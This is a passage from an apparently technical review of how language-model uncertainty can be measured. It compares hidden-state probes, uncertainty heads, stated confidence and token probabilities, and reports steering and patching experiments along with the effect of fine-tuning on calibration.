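|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The head trained on trivia was very good at ranking arithmetic questions by how likely the model was to answer correctly, but its probabilities were far off. It gave low scores to almost everything on LAMBADA. P(IK) measures the chance of a correct answer, which doesn't always reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer between 1 and 100", which a model that picks numbers at random gets right about 75% of the time.

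Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, kept the language model frozen and trained a small transformer of about 10 million parameters to score each factual claim in a long answer. The transformer's inputs are the highest token probabilities and the attention weights, which measure how strongly the language model draws on each of the few preceding tokens. For training, Mistral 7B wrote biographies, and GPT-4o split them into claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. Labelling the answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100.

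The measure below is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding unsupported claims. A perfect detector gets 1, and a random one gets the fraction of claims that are unsupported.

| Subject of the text | Random | Best score without training | Small network on hidden states | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (as in training) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
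| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English biographies, also beat every untrained score in Russian, Chinese and German. Running the head added about 5% to the computing time, not counting the step that splits the text into claims. *Gaokerena* (2026) reuses the design for small Persian medical models.

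This head performed worse when it read hidden states. On validation data it scored 0.642 with attention weights and token probabilities, 0.582 with hidden states alone, and 0.589 with all three. Heads that read hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, which Shelmanov and colleagues attribute to the amount of subject-specific information in those states. A linear probe with a strong penalty is much less able to memorize subjects, which may be why the probes of Xi and colleagues transferred better than this result suggests.

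The labels also limit what a readout can measure. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts trained readouts by whether their labels come from the model's own samples, another model's verdicts or reference answers. The uncertainty head was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so if GPT-4o rates a common falsehood as correct, the head learns to treat it as correct too.

### Probe against stated confidence

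Xi and colleagues tested their probes on four datasets, with 1,000 questions from each and ten answers per question. Only one, TriviaQA, resembles the training data. The others are EntityQuestions (facts about named people, places and things), NQ-open (search queries) and SimpleQA. The table shows ECE, AUROC and Brier score for Qwen3-14B.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Linear probe |
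|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 / 0.83 / 0.184 | 0.015 / 0.95 / 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 / 0.81 / 0.455 | 0.014 / 0.91 / 0.097 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 / 0.71 / 0.416 | 0.078 / 0.83 / 0.177 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 / 0.63 / 0.532 | 0.075 / 0.70 / 0.076 |

The probe also had a lower ECE than stated confidence on Ministral, at 0.023 compared with 0.247 on TriviaQA and 0.043 compared with 0.627 on EntityQuestions. Across both models and all four datasets, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower. The probe scored every Qwen answer, while 28% of Qwen's NQ-open answers contained no stated confidence that a program could read.

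The ratios somewhat overstate the probe's advantage, because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers while the stated numbers were used without any such training. When Xi and colleagues used trivia labels to fit an isotonic map to the stated numbers, ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. But the map transferred badly to the other three sets, where the remapped numbers had an average ECE of 0.274, against 0.056 for the probe. A logistic regression on surface features, such as the length of the reasoning and the number of hesitations, did even worse on those sets, at 0.332.

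On SimpleQA, assigning every answer a 6.6% chance of being correct would have given a Brier score of 0.062, better than the probe's 0.076. The probe's estimates were far less overconfident than the confidence the model stated in words, but on questions this hard they gave an overseer only a weak ranking of which answers were likely to be correct.

Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared probes with stated confidence on five open-weight models and three kinds of task. The best probes applied after the model had answered had a lower ECE than stated confidence, by 0.17 on factual questions and 0.18 on logic, but by only 0.06 on mathematics. Their AUROC was higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07 respectively. Middle layers again gave the best calibration. Probes applied before the answer had a higher ECE in most layers than those applied after it, and on mathematics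 they improved on stated confidence by only 0.01. This makes sense if the model has to work through a problem before its hidden states contain much for a probe to read.

### Pooling many tokens: a forecasting model

A probe on one token misses whatever that token's hidden state doesn't contain. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, therefore combined the hidden states of many tokens. If $X$ is a matrix with one row for each of $N$ tokens, their three ways of pooling the rows are

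$$\phi_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}X^\top \mathbf{1}, \qquad \phi_{\text{attn}} = X^\top \text{softmax}(Xq), \qquad \phi_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

Mean pooling averages the rows. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on a learned vector $q$. Covariance pooling uses two learned matrices, $L$ and $R$, to compress each row to a few numbers, and records which of these tend to be large together. A linear layer then turns the pooled result into a confidence.

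They applied these probes to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained with RLVR to forecast events from news articles. On 3,020 forecasts, a covariance probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were too high: forecasts given 93% came true 70% of the time, and those given 75% came true 44% of the time. AUROC was nearly the same for the probe (0.756) and the stated probabilities (0.758). The probe therefore improved calibration but not ranking here, and recalibrating the stated probabilities might have worked as well. Attention probes ranked forecasts about as well as covariance probes but were overconfident, so the choice of pooling matters for calibration.

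The probes improved both calibration and ranking on two frozen GLM models that Eternis had not trained. For GLM-4.7-Flash, they lowered ECE from 0.287 to 0.054 and raised AUROC from 0.669 to 0.768. Part of the ranking gain may have come from reasoning that already contained the answer. When Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the gain shrank to 0.055 and was no longer statistically clear. For the larger GLM-4.5-Air, the gain remained after a similar check.

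They also fitted a probe to a model trained with DCPO, which rewards stated confidence separately from the answer. On competition mathematics, the probe ranked answers better than any other readout they tried (an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for token probabilities). But the model's stated confidence, after isotonic regression, had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). A developer who has already trained a model to state its confidence may therefore get better ranking from a probe, but not better calibration.

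### Hard questions and wrong answers

Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a readout returns 0.9 for every answer to the first half and 0.1 for every answer to the second. This readout is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all answers is 0.90. But it can't help choose between two possible answers to the same question, such as "1874" and "1871", because it gives them the same score.

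The trivia probes come close to this. For questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, Xi and colleagues measured how often the probe scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. This within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Scoring each answer by how often it appeared gave 0.637 and 0.669, so choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. This weakness matters less for an overseer who gets one answer to each question and has to decide which answers to check.

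The probability scale also depends on the training questions. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the Qwen probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638 for stated confidence. But its ECE was 0.398, and since 94% of the answers were right, that error must be mostly underconfidence. The probe had learned its scale on trivia, where 73% of answers were right. A few labelled mathematics answers would probably be enough to recalibrate it. Without them, an overseer who rejects answers below 0.5 might discard many correct solutions.

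Another weakness would remain even with more labels of this kind. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, asking each question with its options in four different orders. They grouped the questions by whether Qwen's usual answer stayed the same across orders.

| Usual answer across the four orders | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Mean probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
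| Always the same, right | 98.7% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Changes with the order | 42.0% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Always the same, wrong | 4.4% | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The probe scored stable errors lower than stable right answers, but higher than answers that were right 42% of the time. A threshold that catches most of these stable errors would therefore also reject many correct answers. Sampling more answers wouldn't reveal the errors either, since the samples agree.

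### Reasoning failures that a probe misses

How an answer went wrong also matters in long solutions. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3 models' failed solutions to hard mathematics problems and had the model continue from many points in each one. They sampled 8 or 16 continuations per point and counted how many reached the right answer.

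A failure is a capability gap if almost no continuation succeeds, even when the model starts from the problem alone. It is a near miss if success remains possible at every point checked. In the remaining cases, which might be called single-step failures, the model can still reach the solution until some step but not afterwards, for example when all the later work builds on a sign error.

The readout is an auxiliary head of about 16 million parameters that reads the frozen model's hidden states step by step and predicts whether the final answer is right. A wrong answer counts as a missed error if the head assigns it a confidence of 0.5 or more.

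| Type of failure | Missed, 4-billion-parameter model | Missed, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The head is well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.024 for the larger model. About 83% of that model's solutions were right, and when errors are rare, a calibrated head can still score most of them above 0.5. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors. The pattern is still awkward for an overseer, because the errors that get through are mostly ones where the reasoning was already beyond repair.

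The pattern comes partly from how the head was trained. Another head took the same hidden states as input, but its training target for wrong solutions was the success rate of the continuations. A random single-step failure from the larger model had a 0.76 chance of scoring higher than a random near miss with the original head, compared with 0.40 with the new one. The heads differed in other ways too, so the training target may not explain the whole reversal. The new head was also slightly worse at its basic task of separating right solutions from wrong ones.

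The original head had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, but much of this performance was achievable without hidden states. A classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. No single head located the fatal step better than a rule based only on the solution's length. In the main test on the smaller model, the heads came within two steps of the fatal step in 46.3% of cases and the rule in 46.9%. Subhnil and colleagues note that the labels for the fatal step rest on few continuations and may be too noisy for a better head to score higher. Their software also read many hidden states slightly earlier in the text than intended, so a better-built probe might still find the step.

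### Turning probe scores into stated confidence

A probe doesn't help someone who sees only the model's text. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Mielke and colleagues trained a model in 2022 to word its confidence in line with a readout of its internal representations. Xi and colleagues do something similar with numbers, in a method called Probe-SD (SD for self-distillation).

Xi and colleagues sample 20 responses to each training question and score them with the probe. A program then replaces the confidence stated in each response, including any stated in the reasoning, with the probe's score. For example, when asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, Qwen answered "York" with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the training text became "York, 66". Another model discards responses whose wording no longer fits the number,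 such as "definitely" next to 35. Xi and colleagues then fine-tune the base version of the model, from before its reasoning training, on 10,000 of these responses.

| Readout for Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA: ECE / AUROC | Other three sets: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, original model | 0.178 / 0.825 | 0.542 / 0.715 |
| Fine-tuned on measured accuracy | 0.093 / 0.878 | 0.227 / 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 / 0.913 | 0.125 / 0.815 |
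| Probe-SD | 0.024 / 0.928 | 0.113 / 0.783 |
| Probe-SD, one score per question | 0.012 / 0.930 | 0.099 / 0.785 |
| The probe itself | 0.015 / 0.948 | 0.056 / 0.814 |

The new scores account for nearly all of the improvement. When Xi and colleagues left the original confidence numbers in the training text, ECE on the other three sets stayed at 0.522. Accuracy on those sets rose from 25.8% to about 28% with or without the new scores, because of the switch to the base model.

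The version with one score per question replaces each response's score with the average over all 20 responses. Its slightly better results fit the earlier finding that the probe mostly measures question difficulty. ConfTuner, which trains the confidence number directly with a Brier loss, ranked unfamiliar answers better than either version. But when its responses also mentioned a confidence in the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

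Probe scores also made better training labels than measured accuracy, even though they were further from the true success rate. The root-mean-square error was 0.187 for the probe and 0.077 for accuracy measured over ten samples. To find the reason, Xi and colleagues combined the ranking from one kind of label with the values from the other. Labels with the probe's ranking and measured accuracy's values gave an ECE of 0.145 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.233 for labels with measured accuracy's ranking and the probe's values. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because it comes from the model's hidden states, whereas some differences in measured accuracy are not reflected in those states and can only be memorized. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

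An overseer gains a number that anyone can read but loses some calibration and ranking accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Training also makes contradictions rarer. When Xi and colleagues added up the confidence a model gave to mutually exclusive answers, the total exceeded 200% on 33.3% of questions before training and 13.3% after. However, the trained model inherits the probe's overconfidence on consistent errors. Its stated confidence averaged 0.69 on the MMLU questions it got wrong in every order. Developers still need access to hidden states to build the training data.

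### Readable information need not be used

A linear probe that detects an error in a model's hidden states isn't necessarily detecting doubt about the final answer that is missing from the output. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic problems and fitted linear probes to detect it. In all five set-ups, with Qwen and Llama models, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.98, even though a probe on the last token's input embedding was at chance. Some models nevertheless recovered from the planted error on some problems, and the same probes were close to chance at predicting when the final answer would be wrong.

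A logistic regression finds any direction in the hidden states that correlates with the label. Suppose a model's hidden states reflect how often each lighthouse appears in its training text. Answers about famous lighthouses are more often right than answers about obscure ones, so a probe could use this signal to give well-calibrated confidences. The probe would work equally well if the model used the signal only to choose its writing style, or didn't use it at all.

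Sarfati and colleagues also changed the prompt by removing real news articles or inserting a misleading one. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability but not the written reasoning, and the probe's score still moved in the same direction as the probability 79% of the time. That makes the probe useful for auditing. But the article could affect the stated probability and the probe's score separately, so their agreement doesn't show that one depends on the other.

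A failed probe is just as inconclusive, because it may have the wrong form or read the wrong place. Subhnil and colleagues cite an experiment on learning from examples in the prompt, in which adding a vector to the hidden states steered the output in 5 of 72 cases where three decoding methods had failed to read the answer. To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, an experimenter has to change the hidden state and see whether the answer or the stated confidence also changes.

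## Intervention experiments: what a stated confidence measures

Experimenters can change a model's hidden states in several ways while it runs. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a hidden state, usually the average state on high-confidence answers minus the average on low-confidence ones. Activation patching damages part of the input, restores the original hidden state at one token and layer, and measures how much of the original output returns. Activation swapping replaces the hidden state at one token with the state from a different question.

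Intervention experiments can help determine whether stated confidence, token-probability scores and probes are noisy measurements of one quantity or of different quantities. If they measure one quantity, their disagreements are errors, and combining the readouts should reduce them. If they measure different quantities, an overseer has to know which one matters for the decision.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

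In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when a model computes the confidence it states. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, a trivia question and its earlier answer. The answer was followed by a line break, instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions after it. If the model computed its confidence only after the instructions, steering at the line break should have no effect on the rating.

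It moved the rating up or down, most strongly at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon also moved the rating, but at later layers, 30–35. Steering had no effect one token after the line break or at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token.

The swap experiment tests whether the line break holds a confidence or, as it might, just a copy of the answer. In the invented lighthouse example, the model normally rates its answer "1874" as "Highly likely". The experimenter runs the model on another question, whose answer it rates "No chance", and saves the hidden state at the line break. The experimenter then reruns the lighthouse question and replaces the state at its line break, at one layer, with the saved one. The text still contains the lighthouse question and "1874". If the line break holds a confidence, the rating should fall.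 But any foreign state might disrupt the model, so as a control the experimenter also swaps in a state from a different question whose answer the model rates highly. If disruption alone explained the fall, the control would lower the rating just as much.

Kumaran and colleagues ran 400 such swaps into answers with high ratings and 400 into answers with low ratings, and matched the questions and answers for length. Low-confidence states lowered high ratings, high-confidence states raised low ones, and both changes were larger than those the controls produced. The effect peaked at layer 26. Swaps one token later had no such effect.

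They also traced how confidence information moves between tokens by blocking attention between chosen pairs, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control block did. Blocking it from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers. This is consistent with the model gathering confidence from the answer, storing it at the line break and then retrieving it at the colon.

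The line break isn't the only place where the model stores its confidence. Cutting the link between the line break and the colon left about four in five ratings intact, and restoring the line break's state in the patching experiment recovered only 24% of the lost confidence. With the original long prompt, cutting the direct link had no effect, probably because tokens in between carried the information. The experiments show that the model stores a confidence before anyone requests one, but they don't show that it does so in ordinary conversation, because the prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had previously provided.

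The stored state also contains more information than the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. The 38% figure comes from layer 40, later than the layers where the interventions worked best, so it may overstate how much extra information the model retrieves. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even so, the ratings predicted correctness less well than the average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

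Most of the pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, however, replacing the state at the line break with an uninformative average had no effect, apparently because the end of the written reasoning held the same information.

### Predicting the decision better than the truth

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used a two-stage task to examine what stated confidence measures. In the first stage, a model answers a multiple-choice question and then, in a separate call, rates its confidence in the answer. In the second stage, the model sees the question and its answer again and either commits the answer to a user or abstains. The rating prompt doesn't mention this later choice.

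The decision-truth gap compares how well a confidence score predicts that choice with how well it predicts correctness:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term is the chance that a randomly chosen committed answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen withheld one. Kumaran measured the gap for four models without written reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) on each of two benchmarks.

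| Readout | AUROC for correctness | Decision-truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten class labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.50 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

For calibrated token probabilities, the gap was near zero or negative in seven of the eight combinations. The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out one combination in which Gemma 4 almost always answered 100.

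A positive gap alone doesn't show that the ratings measure something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model rates half of its answers 60% and the rest 80%, and withholds every answer rated below 70%. Its ratings predict the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong. The gap is 0.38, even though each rating is just the model's chance of being right.

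Kumaran therefore fitted a straight line that predicts each rating from the calibrated token probability, and kept the part of the rating that the line did not predict. If a rating is the evidence in the token probabilities plus random noise in the report, this remainder should predict neither abstention nor correctness. For class labels, it predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The reverse analysis removed from the token probability the part that the rating could predict. The remainder had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention.

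This rules out the simple threshold account, in which the rating is a noisy copy of the token evidence and the noise affects only the report. But noise that also affects the decision would give the same pattern. For example, the model might estimate its chance of being right, overrate answers that contain familiar names, and use this estimate for both the rating and the later decision. The error would then predict the decision but not correctness, as the remainder does. The analysis therefore can't distinguish a separate readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate of correctness that affects both the rating and the decision.

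The result doesn't depend on the prompt's cautious wording. The standard abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct answer and that it was better to be safe. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on one benchmark fell from 72% to 35%, but the class-label gap was still larger than the token-probability gap in all eight combinations.

The result also extends to reasoning models. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and the reasoning mode of Qwen3 235B on four benchmarks. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median of +0.16. Token probabilities were available in seven combinations, and their gaps centred near zero. But they were a weaker measure of correctness here, and stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in four of the seven. By the end of its reasoning,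 a model has often settled on an answer, so the probability of that answer reflects little of the earlier doubt. An overseer of a reasoning model may therefore do better with stated confidence, even though it predicts the model's own decision better than it predicts correctness.

Kumaran also fitted linear probes to Gemma 4's hidden state just after the answer. The probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The figures for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64. A signal that predicts the decision therefore exists before the model sees the abstention prompt. But the decision should be easier to predict than correctness, whatever the rating measures. The same model makes the decision from the same question and answer, without random sampling, while correctness depends on facts that the model may lack.

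### Steering a model towards abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether changing a confidence signal changes the decision. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain, and steered it at the last token of the prompt. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, because the more confident model also attempted questions it would otherwise have skipped.

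This is less surprising given how the vector was built. Kumaran and colleagues ranked questions by margin, the probability of the model's best answer minus the probability of the abstain option. They then subtracted the average state for low-margin questions from the average state for high-margin ones. The vector therefore partly encodes the choice between answering and abstaining, and steering along it could change abstention even if the model had no separate estimate of correctness. Their statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers and 26% to a change in the decision rule. But the model abstains when the abstain option has the highest probability, so the shift is nearly the same as the decision.

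A steering experiment in the commitment study tests stated confidence more specifically. Kumaran built one vector from Gemma 4's stated ratings and another from its token probabilities, then removed their overlap to isolate the part specific to each. When the model chose between committing and abstaining, adding the stated-confidence part in the low-confidence direction raised abstention. Adding it in the high-confidence direction lowered abstention slightly, from an already low rate. The part specific to token probabilities also changed abstention, so the decision appears to depend on both signals. This is good evidence that the signal behind the stated rating affects behaviour, but it doesn't settle what the signal means, because lowering a sincere estimate of correctness should also make a model abstain more.

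Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found a similar division without steering. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, stated confidence and calibrated token probability each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other. The two readouts correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

The model may also apply a different threshold from the one in its instructions. In a further test, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. When its calibrated token probability was 80%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of about 46%. If it had followed the instruction using that probability, it would have answered at every threshold below 80%.

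### Nearly perpendicular directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared accuracy and stated confidence as directions in the space of hidden states. They fitted one probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly over repeated attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated. Both probes worked on test questions, and in Qwen2.5-7B they explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

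A probe's weights define a direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine for these two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the direction that predicts accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the one that predicts stated confidence.

Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give matching scores. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, one probe can read the first and the other the second. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. This makes it less likely that a single pair of directions missed an overlap, but the scores could still correlate.

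The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When they took differences between average hidden states instead of fitting probes, the cosine reached +0.26 if the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, and fell as low as −0.63 if it asked for a rating and a solution in the same response. The wording of the task may explain this reversal, which they call "reasoning contamination", because the prompt asked for the rating first and they recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. These ratings also forecast whether the model can solve a question, while Kumaran's models rated answers they had already given.

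Steering along the stated-confidence direction changed stated confidence as expected. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average was 45% without steering, 18% at the strongest downward setting tested and 86% at the strongest upward one. Miao and Ungar then chose a steering strength for each question so that the stated number would match the accuracy probe's prediction. With 50 ratings averaged per question, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. As with Probe-SD, the model's stated confidence is then based on a probe's prediction, but this method requires no retraining.

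Readouts also diverge when the experimenter changes the conversation rather than the hidden states. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four readouts through the same dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B. After one more message from the user, expected calibration error (ECE) fell for stated confidence, rose for the answer's average token probability, and hardly changed for P(True). The output of a probe fitted to the model's first answers rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The probe result did not replicate on new questions for four other models. Tran argues that readouts that respond to different messages can't all estimate a single underlying confidence. They might still share a component, but a developer can't assume that when one changes during a conversation, another will change in the same way.

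### Self-evaluation or readiness to commit

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe stated confidence as an evaluation of the answer, while Kumaran describes it as a report of the model's readiness to stand behind the answer. In both accounts, the relevant signal is present just after the answer, before anyone asks for a rating. They differ on what stated confidence adds to token probabilities. The storage experiments show that the stored state contains information beyond those probabilities, but not that this information helps identify right answers. In the multiple-choice tests of non-reasoning models, this information barely helped. When Kumaran used all the readouts together to predict correctness, typically about 2% of what they explained was unique to stated confidence.

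Both descriptions could be right if the model evaluates its answer using cues that make it willing to answer but are only weakly related to whether the answer is correct, such as how familiar a name looks. The rating would then be a real but poor self-evaluation. Raising the penalty for errors before asking for the rating could separate the two descriptions. The rating should fall if it measures readiness to commit and stay the same if it estimates correctness. In Kumaran's task, the model gave its rating before it was told it could abstain, so the task doesn't test this.

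On either account, a high stated confidence and a decision to answer can both reflect the same influence, unrelated to correctness, so they are not two independent signs that an answer is right. For a non-reasoning model, the token probability is a better second check, if the provider exposes it.

The behavioural evidence that these readouts differs covers many models, including large commercial ones, but the intervention experiments cover only a few. Experimenters changed hidden states in Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Magistral Small and three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They steered abstention with the part specific to stated confidence only in Gemma 4. In Gemma 3, the stated-confidence and token-probability vectors overlapped too much to separate, with a cosine of about 0.80, so the division between the two signals may vary between models. None of these experiments used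 a model trained with a confidence reward such as RLCR. Such training may change which internal signal the stated confidence reflects.

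## Before-and-after measurements: what fine-tuning does to each readout

To measure how fine-tuning changes a readout, researchers apply the readout to the same questions before and after a training stage. But fine-tuning also changes the model's answers, which can by itself change the readout's ECE or AUROC.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, OpenAI checked how closely the probability GPT-4 gave each option letter matched how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

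The two plots cover one model on one multiple-choice test, and they don't separate the effects of SFT from those of reinforcement learning. They also measure only calibration, so the ranking of answers may be intact. They therefore don't show that RLHF destroys a model's information about its own uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that adjusting a single temperature largely corrected the calibration of an RLHF model's option probabilities, which suggests that much of the damage was to the scale of those probabilities.

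### Why pretraining should calibrate meanings

Pretraining directly scores single tokens, such as option letters. It is less obvious why a pretrained model should also be calibrated about the meaning of a whole sentence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation.

Semantic confidence is the share of 50 sampled replies to a question that give the most common answer, however they word it. If 35 of the 50 are "Paris", "It's Paris" or similar, semantic confidence is 0.7. The model is calibrated in this sense if the most common answer is right as often as its share indicates, for example on 70% of the questions where the share is 0.7.

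Suppose the share is $c$ on some set of questions, but the largest group is right on only a fraction $a$ of them. The model could multiply the probability of every reply in that group by $e^\tau$ and rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. Its average pretraining loss on these questions would change by

$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

The slope at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$, so a small change in $\tau$ in the right direction lowers the loss whenever confidence and accuracy differ. With $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the best factor $e^\tau$ is about 0.64, which brings the confidence down to 0.6 and lowers the loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

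The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This one has a complication, because the model writes one token at a time and has to start adjusting from the first token. Let $g$ be the chance that a reply starting with the tokens so far, including the candidate next token, will end up in the largest group. The adjusted model should then choose tokens with probability

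$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token})\,(1 - g + g\,e^{\tau})$$

To do this, the model has to predict how likely it is to end up giving its most common answer, but not whether that answer is right. It can plausibly predict what it will say about the capital of France before writing anything, but it usually can't predict its answer to a ten-step arithmetic problem until it has done the steps.

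This leads to three predictions. Pretrained models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Written reasoning can break this calibration, because the model can't reliably predict its answer before writing the reasoning. Reinforcement learning can break it too, because the argument depends on the logarithmic loss used in pretraining and SFT. Calibration could still survive reinforcement learning, but the theory gives no reason to expect that.

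### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

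Written reasoning also hurt the pretrained models' calibration on mathematics, but in the opposite direction, making them underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. The models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

To test the mechanism, they trained small add-on modules to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated. The theory predicts this correlation, though the correlation doesn't establish causation.

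The cleanest before-and-after comparison involves three versions of Mistral-7B: pretrained, after SFT, and after SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better. This fits the theory, since SFT uses a logarithmic loss and DPO doesn't. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the result may not carry over to RLVR.

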